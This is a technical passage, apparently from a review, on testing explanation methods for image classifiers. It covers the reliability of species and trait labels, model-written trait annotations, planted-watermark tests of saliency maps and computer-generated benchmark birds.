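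Another metric measures global importance by comparing a trait's weights across all 200 species with the annotators' values, again by cosine similarity. Many traits scored near zero, and some scored negative. For black eyes, the weights scored −0.63, but the average trait values scored 0.82. The second score should be discounted somewhat because most birds have dark eyes, and when nearly all species share a trait, giving every species the same value would score close to 1.

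The concept location metric measures whether the model finds a trait in the right place. Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap for each trait by weighting the network's feature maps with the trait's concept vector. CUB-200 marks the centres of 12 body parts, and 89 of the 112 traits belong to one of these parts. A trait counts as correctly located if the centre of its body part lies in the brightest area of the heatmap. The most important trait was correctly located in 13.3 per cent of cases when that area covered a twelfth of the picture, 33.4 per cent when it covered a quarter, and 59.0 per cent when it covered half.

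A randomly placed area of the same size would contain the point in about 8.3, 25 and 50 per cent of cases, so the heatmaps did only slightly better than chance. That small advantage could come from highlighting the whole bird, since its parts are more often near the middle of the picture than in the corners. The examples fit this explanation. The heatmap for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the entire body, and one for "blue crown" was brightest around the leg. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that the post-hoc models were not designed to produce heatmaps, so their own method of drawing the heatmaps may account for part of the failure.

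## How reliable are the trait labels used as the answer key?

Scoring an explanation against a list of traits treats the list as correct, so a mistake in the list counts as a mistake in the explanation. The CoProNN and FLUENT tests both used class templates, which assign the same traits to every image in a class. Every green metallic sweat bee, for example, was assumed to have pollen on its hind legs. An expert's description can fail to match a particular photograph for many reasons.

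### From the expert's list to one photograph

The trait labels depend on the species name, which may be wrong. Suppose a photograph shows *A. flavipes*, and an explanation correctly lists only the shiny brown abdomen. Its cosine similarity score would be 0.71 if someone had mislabelled the bee as *A. bicolor*, and 0 if they had mislabelled it as *A. fulva*. The outlines of body parts in the wild bee data don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on the species.

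Even when a photo is labelled with the right species, the trait may be hidden, as Mirhaji and colleagues pointed out for the legs, or out of focus. A sharp picture of the legs may still show no pollen, because male bees do not collect it and a female that has just left her nest may not have any yet. Other species vary much more. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* mentions the European rhinoceros beetle, whose males and females look different, and the Asian lady beetle, which varies in colour and pattern. A tester could write separate trait lists for males and females, but would need to know the sex of each animal. Sex and life stage are optional fields on iNaturalist, and most records have neither, according to Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*.

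A trait list can also be entirely correct and still be a poor answer key. Of the three groups in the FLUENT test, only the sweat bees are green and only they lack a fuzzy body, so either trait is enough to identify them. The expert rule has four traits. If a classifier uses only colour, a complete explanation of its answer would name only colour, and it would lose marks for leaving out three traits the classifier never used.

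### What "research grade" means

iNaturalist's volunteers supplied the names in the wild bee data. Under the current rule, set out in iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, a record needs a date, a location, and a photograph or sound recording of a wild organism. It normally becomes research grade when more than two-thirds of its identifiers agree on the species. Callaghan and colleagues explain that two out of two is enough, as is three out of four. Two out of three is not, although Chiaburu and colleagues gave that as the requirement in 2022. Identifiers need no qualifications, and an expert's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

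iNaturalist estimates the error rate by drawing a random sample of records and asking experienced users to identify them again. iNaturalist (2024) reports a test with 10,000 records and more than 2,750 of these validators, in which 95 per cent of the research-grade records were correct. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) gives the same figure for the next test. A more recent test, which Callaghan and colleagues cite, found 1 per cent of research-grade records incorrect and another 8 per cent uncertain.

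The uncertain records are a problem for trait tests too. When a validator can confirm the genus but not the species, the picture may not show the deciding trait. The species name could still be right, but the trait list would include something that nobody can see in the picture. Some records are uncertain for other reasons. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user describes good records that validators confirmed only to genus because the subspecies was not their local one.

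The average accuracy across all of iNaturalist is also a poor guide to accuracy for a particular group of bees. In the test with 10,000 records, the names given to common European fungi were correct only 81 per cent of the time (margin of error 68 to 91 per cent). In the forum discussion of a 2026 test of the same size, a user points out that species and other groups with 100 or fewer records were least likely to have a correct name, and those with more than 100,000 were most likely. None of these figures is specific to mining bees.

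Errors probably cluster among lookalike species, because people confuse them. If half the photographs in a collection show unmistakable species and have no errors, an average error rate of 5 per cent means 10 per cent in the other half, which is where the pictures for a fine-grained test come from.

The estimates also depend on the validators being right. Some users worried that validators might confirm species they couldn't have identified on their own. After the first test, iNaturalist added a check for records whose photographs show unrelated subjects. If a researcher downloads the photographs from such a record separately, they all get the same species name, so some are mislabeled.

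### Bumblebees that share one label

Chiaburu and colleagues merged four bumblebee species into one label, the *Bombus lucorum* complex: *B. lucorum*, *B. cryptarum*, *B. terrestris* and *B. magnus*. All four have yellow and black bands. CoProNN's answer vector gives *B. lucorum* the trait "fuzzy yellow with black stripes", which separates all four from the mining bees but cannot explain why a bee is *B. lucorum* and not *B. cryptarum*. If the photograph shows no difference between those two, the right answer is that the species cannot be determined from the picture.

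Trait vectors cannot represent this. A tester who kept the four labels would have to write four trait lists, which would either be identical or differ in ways nobody could see in the pictures. If the four species live in different places, a classifier might still identify them better than chance by using the landscape.

Research-grade photographs of these species still exist, including the six of *B. magnus* in the wild bee test set. The people who agreed on that name may have relied on the location, or the photographer may have examined the bee by hand, so their agreement is not evidence that the photograph shows a trait that proves the name.

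iNaturalist's rule allows for such cases. A record can become research grade at any level below family if the community votes that nobody can improve on the identification. Merging the four bumblebees follows the same logic. It gives up some detail, but visible traits can then justify the label.

### Marking each photograph

Labels for individual photographs can leave out traits that a photograph doesn't show, such as a hidden leg or missing pollen. CUB-200 has such labels, because annotators recorded which attributes from a long list they saw on each bird. But annotators make mistakes, and the tests on birds with substituted traits give indirect evidence of this. On ordinary CUB photographs, the standard concept bottleneck model agreed with the labels about 14 percentage points less often when each image had its own labels than when all images of a species shared one set.

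Part of that gap is presumably real variation between photographs, which is harder to predict than a fixed list, and part is probably noise. If annotators are wrong about a trait in a tenth of the pictures, even a perfect detector will agree with them only 90 per cent of the time. The size of the gap does not show how much comes from noise and how much from variation. A common remedy is a majority vote within each species, so that if most of the labelled blue jays have a blue crown, all of them are labelled as having one. The vote removes careless errors, but it also overrules the annotators who correctly reported that they could not see the crown, and it turns the labels back into a class template.

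CUB's attributes are also not enough to separate very similar birds, such as Bohemian and cedar waxwings, according to *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers therefore chose five species that people often misidentify, two waxwings and three sparrows, and took two to four distinguishing features for each from AllAboutBirds, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide. They paid an experienced annotator $125 to outline these features on 300 photographs, 60 per species. The annotator was not to guess the location of any feature that wasn't clearly visible.

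Kondapaneni and colleagues then reviewed every image and asked for corrections. They finished this before testing any explanation method, so they could not adjust the outlines to suit a result. But only one person drew the outlines, so there is no measure of how closely two annotators would agree on, say, the edges of a song sparrow's whitish moustache stripe.

The test also shows how a careful key can mismatch a network. Kondapaneni and colleagues scored each saliency map by intersection over union, the area that the highlighted region $A$ and the mask $M$ have in common divided by the area they cover together:

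$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

A single mask covers both of the Bohemian waxwing's white wing stripes, but the maps showed them as separate features. If the stripes are equal in size, a map that covers one of them perfectly scores only 0.5. For the white-crowned sparrow, the maps instead combined the orange beak with the black-striped crown, which the guide describes separately, and this also lowers the score. In both cases, the network may be using the right pixels but grouping them differently from the experts.

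The key was also incomplete. Some groups of maps matched none of the chosen features. One of these groups highlighted the white-throated sparrow's white wingbars, which the guide describes but the annotator had not outlined. Kondapaneni and colleagues matched another group, for the cedar waxwing, to the guide's remark that foraging birds perch at the tips of thin branches. That match is less reassuring because a network that relied on the twig would be using a shortcut, even though the guide mentions the perch.

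The cedar waxwing's white undertail was in the answer key, but every explanation method scored poorly on it, and Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network did not detect it. The classifier still identified every cedar waxwing in its test set, apparently using other evidence such as the yellow belly. A faithful explanation could therefore leave out the undertail.

### Letting models write the labels

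Outlining features by hand cost about 42 cents per photograph, not counting the researchers' time, which is expensive for a collection of millions. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) instead used models to produce about 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 pictures of 736 species from BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect specimen images.

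The pipeline starts by finding parts of the animal. The pretrained network DINOv2 turns a picture into lists of activations, and a second network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list $z$ as 24,576 numbers $g(z)$, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those numbers. Training minimises

$$\|z-\tilde z\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal R(g(z))$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the rebuilt list, $\mathcal R$ is a penalty for having many active units, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. Because only a few units can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one recurring feature. One unit in the trained autoencoder responded to wings and another to antennae.

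A program then selects units that are typical of a species. It counts how often each unit is strongly active in pictures of the species and in pictures of its whole genus, and converts each count to a share of all strong activations in those pictures. A unit passes if both shares exceed a threshold and the species' share is larger than the genus's. For example, if a unit for orange hair makes up 2 per cent of the strong activations in *A. bicolor* and 0.8 per cent in all *Andrena* bees, it passes with a threshold of 0.3 per cent. But a unit for thin legs with shares of 1.1 and 1.0 per cent also passes, because the program does not require a minimum difference. The program also compares a species only with its own genus, although a lookalike may belong to another genus.

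To get a description, the program takes three pictures of the species and draws boxes where the selected unit is active. It then prompts Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that accepts images, to describe the body part in each box, or answer "background", and to list the traits that all three pictures share. The prompt does not name the species and tells the model to use only what is visible, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorized traits. Requiring agreement among three pictures removes accidental details, but it can also remove real traits. For example, a trait that only females have is dropped if one of the three animals is male.

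Three of the paper's authors checked the results by scoring 30 randomly chosen descriptions from each version of the pipeline on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means correct apart from one minor imprecision. The average was 3.91 with the autoencoder and 3.15 when the language model described whole pictures without boxes. A sample of 30 is probably enough to show a difference that large, but not to choose between settings that scored 3.91 and 3.87.

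A model with a high average rating can also invent traits. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, had the highest average rating in the comparison, 4.04. In one example, the boxes fell on the background of three pictures, but GPT-5 mini described wings, legs and a glossy body. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly found no shared trait.

The rating scale has a more basic limitation for species identification: it measures whether a description fits the picture, not whether the trait separates the species from others. In the paper's examples, the pipeline gave the same description, "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", for the spider *Agyneta straminicola* and for *Thymoites guanicae*, a spider from a different genus. The description may be true of both, but it cannot explain why a picture shows one species rather than the other.

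Pahuja and colleagues also tested whether the trait descriptions help a model identify insects. They trained BioCLIP, a biological image and text model, on their pictures and tested it on field photographs. Training with captions that contained only species names raised its accuracy from 34.8 to 39.6 per cent. Adding traits to the captions raised it by only another 0.3 points, to 39.9 per cent.

### An entomologist reads the explanations

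Expert review of models' written explanations also shows the gap between a visible trait and a diagnostic one. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) asked language models that accept images to classify insects by order, family, genus and species, and to justify each answer in 50 to 60 words. An entomologist reviewed the answers for about 20 pictures. Most of the published examples are moths.

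In one case, the model labelled a moth as *Rivula propinqualis*, and its explanation listed the straw-yellow colour, resting posture and faint wing stripes. These traits are real, but many unrelated genera share them. An entomologist noticed that the wing spots did not quite match, and that the species lives more than 1,000 kilometres further north. The moth might belong to an undescribed species, in which case no existing trait list would be right.

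In another explanation, the model named the correct order and family but cited features that were not visible in the picture, including a coiled tongue and hearing organs. A test that checked only the order and family names would have passed this explanation. The model then chose the species *Ponometia candefacta*, partly because the moth supposedly mimics a bird dropping, but the entomologist rejected that identification.

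Some of the reasoning was acceptable. For a bug in the family Coreidae, the model cited piercing mouthparts and widened hind legs, and the entomologist accepted the order and family. The model chose the wrong genus but left the species as unknown.

The review can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Chiranjeevi and colleagues deliberately picked pictures for which the model gave a more specific name than the expert would. Models newer than those of 2025 may also do better. But the examples show that a reviewer has to check both whether a trait is visible and whether too many other species share it. The rating scale for the automatic descriptions catches only invisible traits.

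### Can one model's labels judge another model?

Imperfect labels can still rank explanation methods correctly if their mistakes are unrelated to the explanations. Suppose each yes-or-no trait label is right with probability $q$, and an explanation is right about the trait with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured score is

$$m=aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

If 90 per cent of the labels are right, a method that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 66 per cent. The better method still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. Detecting a smaller gap takes a larger test, which cheap labels make affordable. Qwen's descriptions cost about 0.4 cents each at public prices.

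The argument fails if the labeller and the explanation make the same mistakes. If the labels are 90 per cent accurate, a perfect explanation would score 90 per cent, and one that copied every labelling error would score 100 per cent. The two could easily share mistakes when both depend on the same pretrained network. If DINOv2 does not register a fine pattern of wing veins, the autoencoder cannot find it and the answer key will omit it. An explanation of a classifier built on DINOv2 could then also omit the pattern without lowering its score. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that important biological traits may be underrepresented if the network favours generic visual concepts.

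Models trained on pictures and captions may also share a bias toward a species' usual appearance. In the tests with substituted bird traits, even the best such model sometimes chose the original trait. A labeller with this bias would mark a yellow-crowned blue jay as blue-crowned, and would score an explainer that made the same error as correct.

The case for model-written labels is therefore strongest when they serve as a draft. Pahuja and colleagues themselves treat the autoencoder's units as candidates that need checking, not as the true traits. An entomologist from outside the project could check a random sample for whether each trait is visible and whether it separates the species from its lookalikes. The sample would also give an estimate of $q$, and if the mistakes are independent, a tester could correct the scores:

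$$a=\frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

For the method that scored 74 per cent, this correction gives the true score of 80 per cent. For the explanation that copied every labelling error, it gives an impossible 112.5 per cent, a clear sign that the mistakes were not independent. An explanation that shared fewer of the labelling errors could still get an inflated score below 100 per cent, so a tester would also need to score some explanations directly against the expert's answers.

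## What happens when the decisive cue is planted in the image?

A correct explanation points to the planted cue only if the classifier uses that cue, and making sure that it does is hard.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used the background as the planted cue. They put every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest background, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. They concluded that it had learned the background, so a correct saliency map should highlight the background and leave out the animal.

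Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of this answer, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 against a mask of the whole background, and from 0.78 to 0.98 when they weighted the background by a saliency map of the same scene without the animal. They took both results as evidence that the methods find the background. The higher scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a saliency map supplied part of the answer. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under added noise, scored 0.98 on the weighted version and 0.075 on the plain mask.

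Zhou and colleagues dispute the assumption that the network must rely on the background. The 97 per cent shows that the background is enough for the network, but the animal might also be enough. When they trained a model on the same data, it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. A map that highlights the dog could therefore be right. The same redundancy confounds deletion tests when either the thorax or the abdomen is enough to identify a bee. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole still shows the dog's outline, so even importance that falls entirely on the background may come from the animal's shape.

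### Making the natural traits useless

Their own method removes the alternative. It starts with photographs of two easily confused species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. For each photograph, a program keeps the original label with probability $r$ and otherwise swaps it for the other species' label. It then alters the photographs according to the resulting labels, for example by adding a watermark to every picture now labelled as a common tern.

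Suppose $r$ is 0.7. Out of 100 photographs of common terns, about 70 keep their label and 30 become "Forster's terns". Nothing about the birds reveals which 30 changed, so a perfect birdwatcher who ignored the watermark would agree with the new labels only 70 per cent of the time. In general, the expected accuracy without the planted cue is at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

At $r=0.5$, the new labels are coin flips and the ceiling is 50 per cent. The watermark still matches the new label every time, so a network that detects it can reach 100 per cent. A network could memorise the flipped labels of its training photographs, but that would not help with new ones. So if its expected accuracy on new photographs is above the ceiling, it must be using the watermark.

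A finite test leaves some room for luck. For a model that ignores the cue, the probability of getting at least $c$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=c}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Each pair of species in the bird experiments had 200 test images, so 95 per cent accuracy means 190 correct answers. If the ceiling for a model that ignores the cue is 50 per cent, its probability of scoring at least that high by luck is about $1.5\times10^{-44}$. With $r=0.9$, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the probability is about 0.8 per cent, so a few out of several hundred such models could pass.

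Accuracy above the ceiling proves that a model uses the cue, but the model may use other features too. At $r=0.5$, the natural traits carry no information about the label, so relying on them can only cause mistakes. A model with 95 per cent accuracy makes few mistakes, so it can rely on those traits only slightly.

### Where a cue could have been

A model can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose every picture labelled "common tern" has the watermark at the top, and every picture labelled "Forster's tern" has it at the bottom. A network could check only the top edge and answer "Forster's tern" whenever the watermark is missing there. A correct saliency map for that answer highlights an empty strip at the top, but a tester who accepted only the watermark at the bottom would reject the map.

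Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place the program could have altered under any label as part of the correct region, and they criticise earlier tests, including the one with dogs and birds, for not doing so. In their watermark experiments, the mark appears at a random position inside a rectangle, and only on pictures with one of the two labels. The correct region is the whole rectangle, in both marked and unmarked pictures.

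Their score is the share inside the mask, as in the wild bee study, but the mask covers the altered region instead of the bee. It uses the absolute values of the pixels' scores. The chance level is again the fraction of the picture that the region covers. If the network relies almost entirely on the planted cue, a correct map should score close to 1 whatever the size of the region.

### What the maps found in the bird photographs

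To find difficult pairs of species, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on CUB-200 and picked the four pairs it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. They trained 100 networks from scratch, each on a random pair with labels assigned by coin flip and one of five changes to the images: a blur around the edge, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe of shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, or a watermark reading "IMG" followed by four random digits.

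Zhou and colleagues examined saliency maps for the networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate, about 70 of the 100. They used five methods: the gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture. None consistently scored close to 1. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 per cent where the region covered 40 per cent of the image.

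At that score, an average pixel inside the region has about 3.3 times the importance of one outside it, yet 31 per cent of the map's importance still falls on pixels that carry no information about the label. A saliency map can therefore highlight an area that the network hardly uses. The maps in the wild bee study had a similar ratio, if the rough estimate of the bees' size is correct, so the importance they put on the background is poor evidence that the bee classifier used it.

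The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for a watermark and chooses the other label if it finds none, which leaves little for a map to highlight. Methods that alter the picture are also limited by the changes they can make. LIME, for example, can grey out a watermark but cannot add one. Experts recognise some species partly by what they lack, such as the bumblebee's missing leg hair, and a saliency map could easily leave out that part of the reason.

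An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows that some explanation methods can point to where a missing cue would have been. It adds a white square, five pixels wide, to the top-left corner of every training picture of a car and to no picture of a cat. The resulting network was 98 per cent accurate on marked test images and 63 per cent on clean ones, so it relied heavily on the square. On marked images, the highest point of a basic saliency map fell inside the square 96 per cent of the time, and Grad-CAM's always did. On clean images, the highest point fell where the square would have been 56 per cent of the time for the saliency map and 92 per cent for Grad-CAM. The square was always in the same place, so its absence was probably easier to locate than that of a watermark whose position varies. The exercise counts only the highest point, so it does not measure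 how much importance fell elsewhere.

### Fainter cues and easier birds

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the maps during training. A network trained on coin-flip labels can only become more accurate by relying more on the planted cue, so the share should rise with accuracy. It did for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations.

A test on another 100 networks varied the cue's strength but not its region. For example, the watermark's font grew from 7 to 15 pixels, and the proportion of random pixels in the stripe rose from 2 to 10 per cent. SHAP gave a larger share to larger watermarks, but no other combination of method and cue showed a consistent trend. Even SHAP's result is discouraging, because people can spot a large watermark themselves and need a saliency map most when the cue is faint.

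In the last bird experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the natural traits gradually became informative again. They worked out how much credit the cue should get using the Shapley value, the rule for dividing credit on which SHAP is based. A perfect classifier with $r=0.8$ would be 50 per cent accurate with no information, at most 80 per cent with the bird alone, and 100 per cent with the watermark. The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes after the bird, an average of at least 35. It should therefore get at least 35 of the 50 points gained in total, or 70 per cent of the credit. For any $r$ from 0.5 to 1, the watermark's minimum share is $1.5-r$.

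SHAP's share for watermarks clearly fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The gradient also stayed within the predicted range, but only on pictures with the watermark. The other changes did not produce this pattern, even with SHAP. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of similar species with pairs of distinct ones, such as the common tern and the fish crow. Natural traits should be easier for a network to use when the birds look very different, which would leave less importance for the planted cue. The researchers saw no clear difference, but they could easily have missed one with only two pairs of each kind and one network per setting.

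These failures are weaker evidence than the ones with coin-flip labels. The calculation divides up accuracy over many photographs, while a saliency map explains the score of one photograph. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that no standard answer exists once $r$ is above 0.5. At $r=1$ the ceiling is 100 per cent, so accuracy no longer proves that the network uses the watermark.

### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

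A map can also score well in a watermark test for the wrong reason. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half the dogs and half the cats had one, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. They made maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and three other methods.

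The networks trained on the uneven version learned to use the watermark. Their average score for separating cats from dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. Yet the maps looked much the same for all three kinds of network. Whether a test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to that area, compared with at most 3 per cent for whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no classifier.

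An explanation may legitimately assign some importance to an uninformative watermark, because a network may have to detect the watermark to recognize the animal behind it. Clark and colleagues discuss this possibility for the version with equal numbers. The networks trained without watermarks could not have learned to do this. Watermarks made them slightly less accurate, so the marked pixels affected their output, but much less than in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

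This suggests that the bird results may also reflect how conspicuous the watermarks were. A map that highlights conspicuous pixels would detect a watermark better than its absence, and a large watermark better than a small one. But conspicuousness would not explain why SHAP's share rose during training, since the watermarks on the test photographs stayed the same while the network changed. SHAP therefore seems to have tracked the network's reliance on the watermark to some extent.

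A planted-cue test needs a control, such as a second network trained on pictures where the same watermark appears equally often with both labels. A good method should give the watermark much more importance for the network that depends on it. Zhou and colleagues state that uninformative features should get almost no importance, but they tested this only on text models, not on the bird images.

### A network with weights set by hand

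Even when a network must use a planted cue, it may use only part of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *AttributionLab* with two drawings, each with two shapes that were both meant to count as the cue. One drawing had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right. A network trained to tell the drawings apart reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the central shapes. It still got both drawings right when only the shapes near the edge remained, but only one right with the central shapes alone, which is no better than guessing.

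The demonstration used one training image per class, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It matters most for tests that require a map to cover the entire cue. Domeniconi and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare maps with masks of whole shapes in their *Where's Waldo?* pictures. If a network recognised a filled square by a quarter of its pixels, a map that highlighted exactly those pixels would score only 0.5. The same map would still score 1 on the measure Zhou and colleagues used, the share of importance inside the region, because that measure does not require the map to fill the region.

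Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the uncertainty by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their main network counts colours. Each picture has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background, and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels. For each colour, the network checks the red, green and blue values of every pixel separately. A check gives 1 if the value is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and the detector combines the three:

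$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2)$$

A detector for orange (255, 127, 0) outputs 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 for a pixel of exactly that colour and 0 for a pixel of (255, 127, 1), although the two look the same. Further layers add up the detections, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts equally in its favour, every pixel of the other three colours counts against it, and the background has no effect.

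The network also has extra channels that respond to any colour outside this set and disturb the result unpredictably. They imitate how trained networks can react to unfamiliar images.

Zhang, Li and colleagues scored each map by precision, the share of importance on relevant pixels, and recall, the amount of importance the relevant pixels received out of the maximum possible. They combined the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5:

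$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Method | Passed with | Failed with |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | the true background colour as baseline | a black baseline |
| Occlusion, which covers one small window at a time | the true background colour as filling | black filling |
| LIME | patches from the segmentation programs SAM or Quickshift | patches from another program, Felzenszwalb |
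| DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP | signs ignored | positive or negative importance scored alone |
| Grad-CAM | positive importance only, scored against a blurred answer | cannot show negative importance |

Most of the methods could pass or fail depending on a setting. Integrated Gradients failed when its baseline was changed from the true background colour to black, even though the two looked almost the same (the background had the value 20 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 255). Black is the usual baseline for photographs, where nobody knows the right one. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. For a bee, that would mean marking part of the orange hair as evidence for *A. bicolor* and part of it as evidence against.

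The baseline result depends partly on how Zhang, Li and colleagues built the network. They made the extra channels respond to black, and a trained network would probably react less sharply to such a small change. They acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they treat the test as a way to reject methods, not to certify them.

Because they knew the answer, they could also check deletion and insertion tests. They ranked eight methods by each test and compared each ranking with the ranking by F1. The correlation was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. Without the channels that react to unfamiliar colours, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.42, which supports the concern that altered images distort these tests.

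### Is a watermark anything like a wing vein?

One objection to all these experiments is that a method might fail on a watermark and work on a diagnostic trait, or the reverse. A watermark has hard edges and is unrelated to the bird, while a trait such as the pattern of a wing vein is thin, lies among similar veins, and varies between individuals. Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments as "unit tests", the checks that programmers run on software before relying on it. They recommend that developers first train a model that has to use a known cue, and make sure the chosen method finds that cue before applying the method to the real classifier. On this view, a method that misses the only useful cue in a picture deserves less trust when the cue is subtle and competes with others.

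I have no answer to the reply when a method fails on every kind of cue, but the reply is weaker when the planted cue is of a kind that the particular method handles poorly.

LIME's patches tend to follow visible boundaries, so they may fit an orange thorax well but cut across a stripe of slightly shifted colours. Grad-CAM's coarse cells spill over the edges of a narrow stripe, which matters less for a thorax that fills a quarter of the frame. Failure on such a stripe is therefore stronger evidence against using the method on cues of similar size and contrast than on larger or more distinct ones.

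A watermark is a realistic cue for testing whether explanations can find shortcuts. Photographs of one species may all come from the same museum, with the same label in the corner or the same camera's colour cast. Zhou and colleagues designed their five changes to imitate such accidents, so the poor results are direct evidence that a saliency map might miss them.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using image-generating models to plant more natural cues. A researcher could take photographs of a single bee species, assign each one of two labels by coin flip, and recolour the hair on the thorax in the photographs with one of the labels. The accuracy ceiling without the cue would still be 50 per cent, and the correct region would be the thorax. The network might detect traces of the editing instead of the colour, but those traces would lie in the same region, so the share of attribution there would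 still be a fair score.

The choice of network also limits the bird results. Zhou and colleagues used only ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of explanation methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

Different tests with built-in answers also favour different methods. In *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) reviewed sixteen such tests on images, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, and found no agreement on which of 32 explanation methods is best. They call for a common framework, but some disagreement would probably remain even with one, because the results in *AttributionLab* depended on the choice of baseline or patches. A biologist may learn more from one test whose cue resembles the trait of interest than from an average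 over all sixteen.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure how much a model uses a body part by removing that part from a computer-generated bird, and they extend the method to silhouettes, time series and tables. They measure the change in the model's output, so the result is valid even for a model that makes many mistakes, such as their time-series classifier, which has an F1 score of 0.63. Label reassignment doesn't guarantee a valid result for a model that stays below the ceiling.

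## What do computer-generated birds show that photographs cannot?

A computer can draw the same bird with and without its beak. Nobody can photograph such a pair, and painting the beak out of a photograph produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a collection of artificial birds so that they could remove any part, measure how the classifier's output changed, and compare that change with the importance an explanation assigned to the part.

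### Fifty species made from 26 parts

A program makes every bird by adding parts to the same plain body. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which vary in shape, colour or both. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, and the researchers drew 50 at random to serve as species. The collection has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert named 97.4 per cent of the test birds correctly.

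In the computer-generated images, the background gives no clue to the species. When Hesse and colleagues removed all five of the bird's parts, classification was no better than guessing. A network that names nearly every bird correctly must therefore be using the parts, whereas high accuracy on photographs of wild bees does not show that a classifier uses the bee. The network's accuracy does not show which parts it uses, because fewer than five are often enough to identify the species.

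Hesse and colleagues also trained the network on incomplete birds. In half of the training images, the program removed between zero and five parts at random, so a test image with a missing beak resembles images from training. A bird without a tail may fit two species equally well, in which case the training treats both as correct with equal probability. ROAR, the test that deletes pixels and retrains, deals with unfamiliar images by explaining one network and testing another. FunnyBirds explains and tests the same network, but that network must have been trained on incomplete birds, which rules out existing bird classifiers.

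### Five numbers for each bird

A part's measured importance is how much the species' score falls when the part is removed. If the score is 12 for the complete bird and 7 without the beak, the beak's importance is 5. Repeating this for all five parts gives the importance of each one to the model.

Explanations come in different forms, so Hesse and colleagues convert each one into an importance score for every part and a set of important parts. For a heatmap, they widen each part's outline slightly to include the edges, then add up the pixel values inside it to get the part's score. A part counts as important if its score is more than a certain percentage of the map's total. LIME's maps only mark pixels as important or unimportant, so they give a set of important parts but no scores.

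ProtoPNet needs a different conversion. This classifier compares patches of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from training images, and its explanations have the form "this looks like that". Hesse and colleagues drew a box around each matching patch and scored the box by multiplying the patch's similarity to the prototype by the prototype's weight for the species. A part's importance is the sum of the scores of the boxes that cover it.

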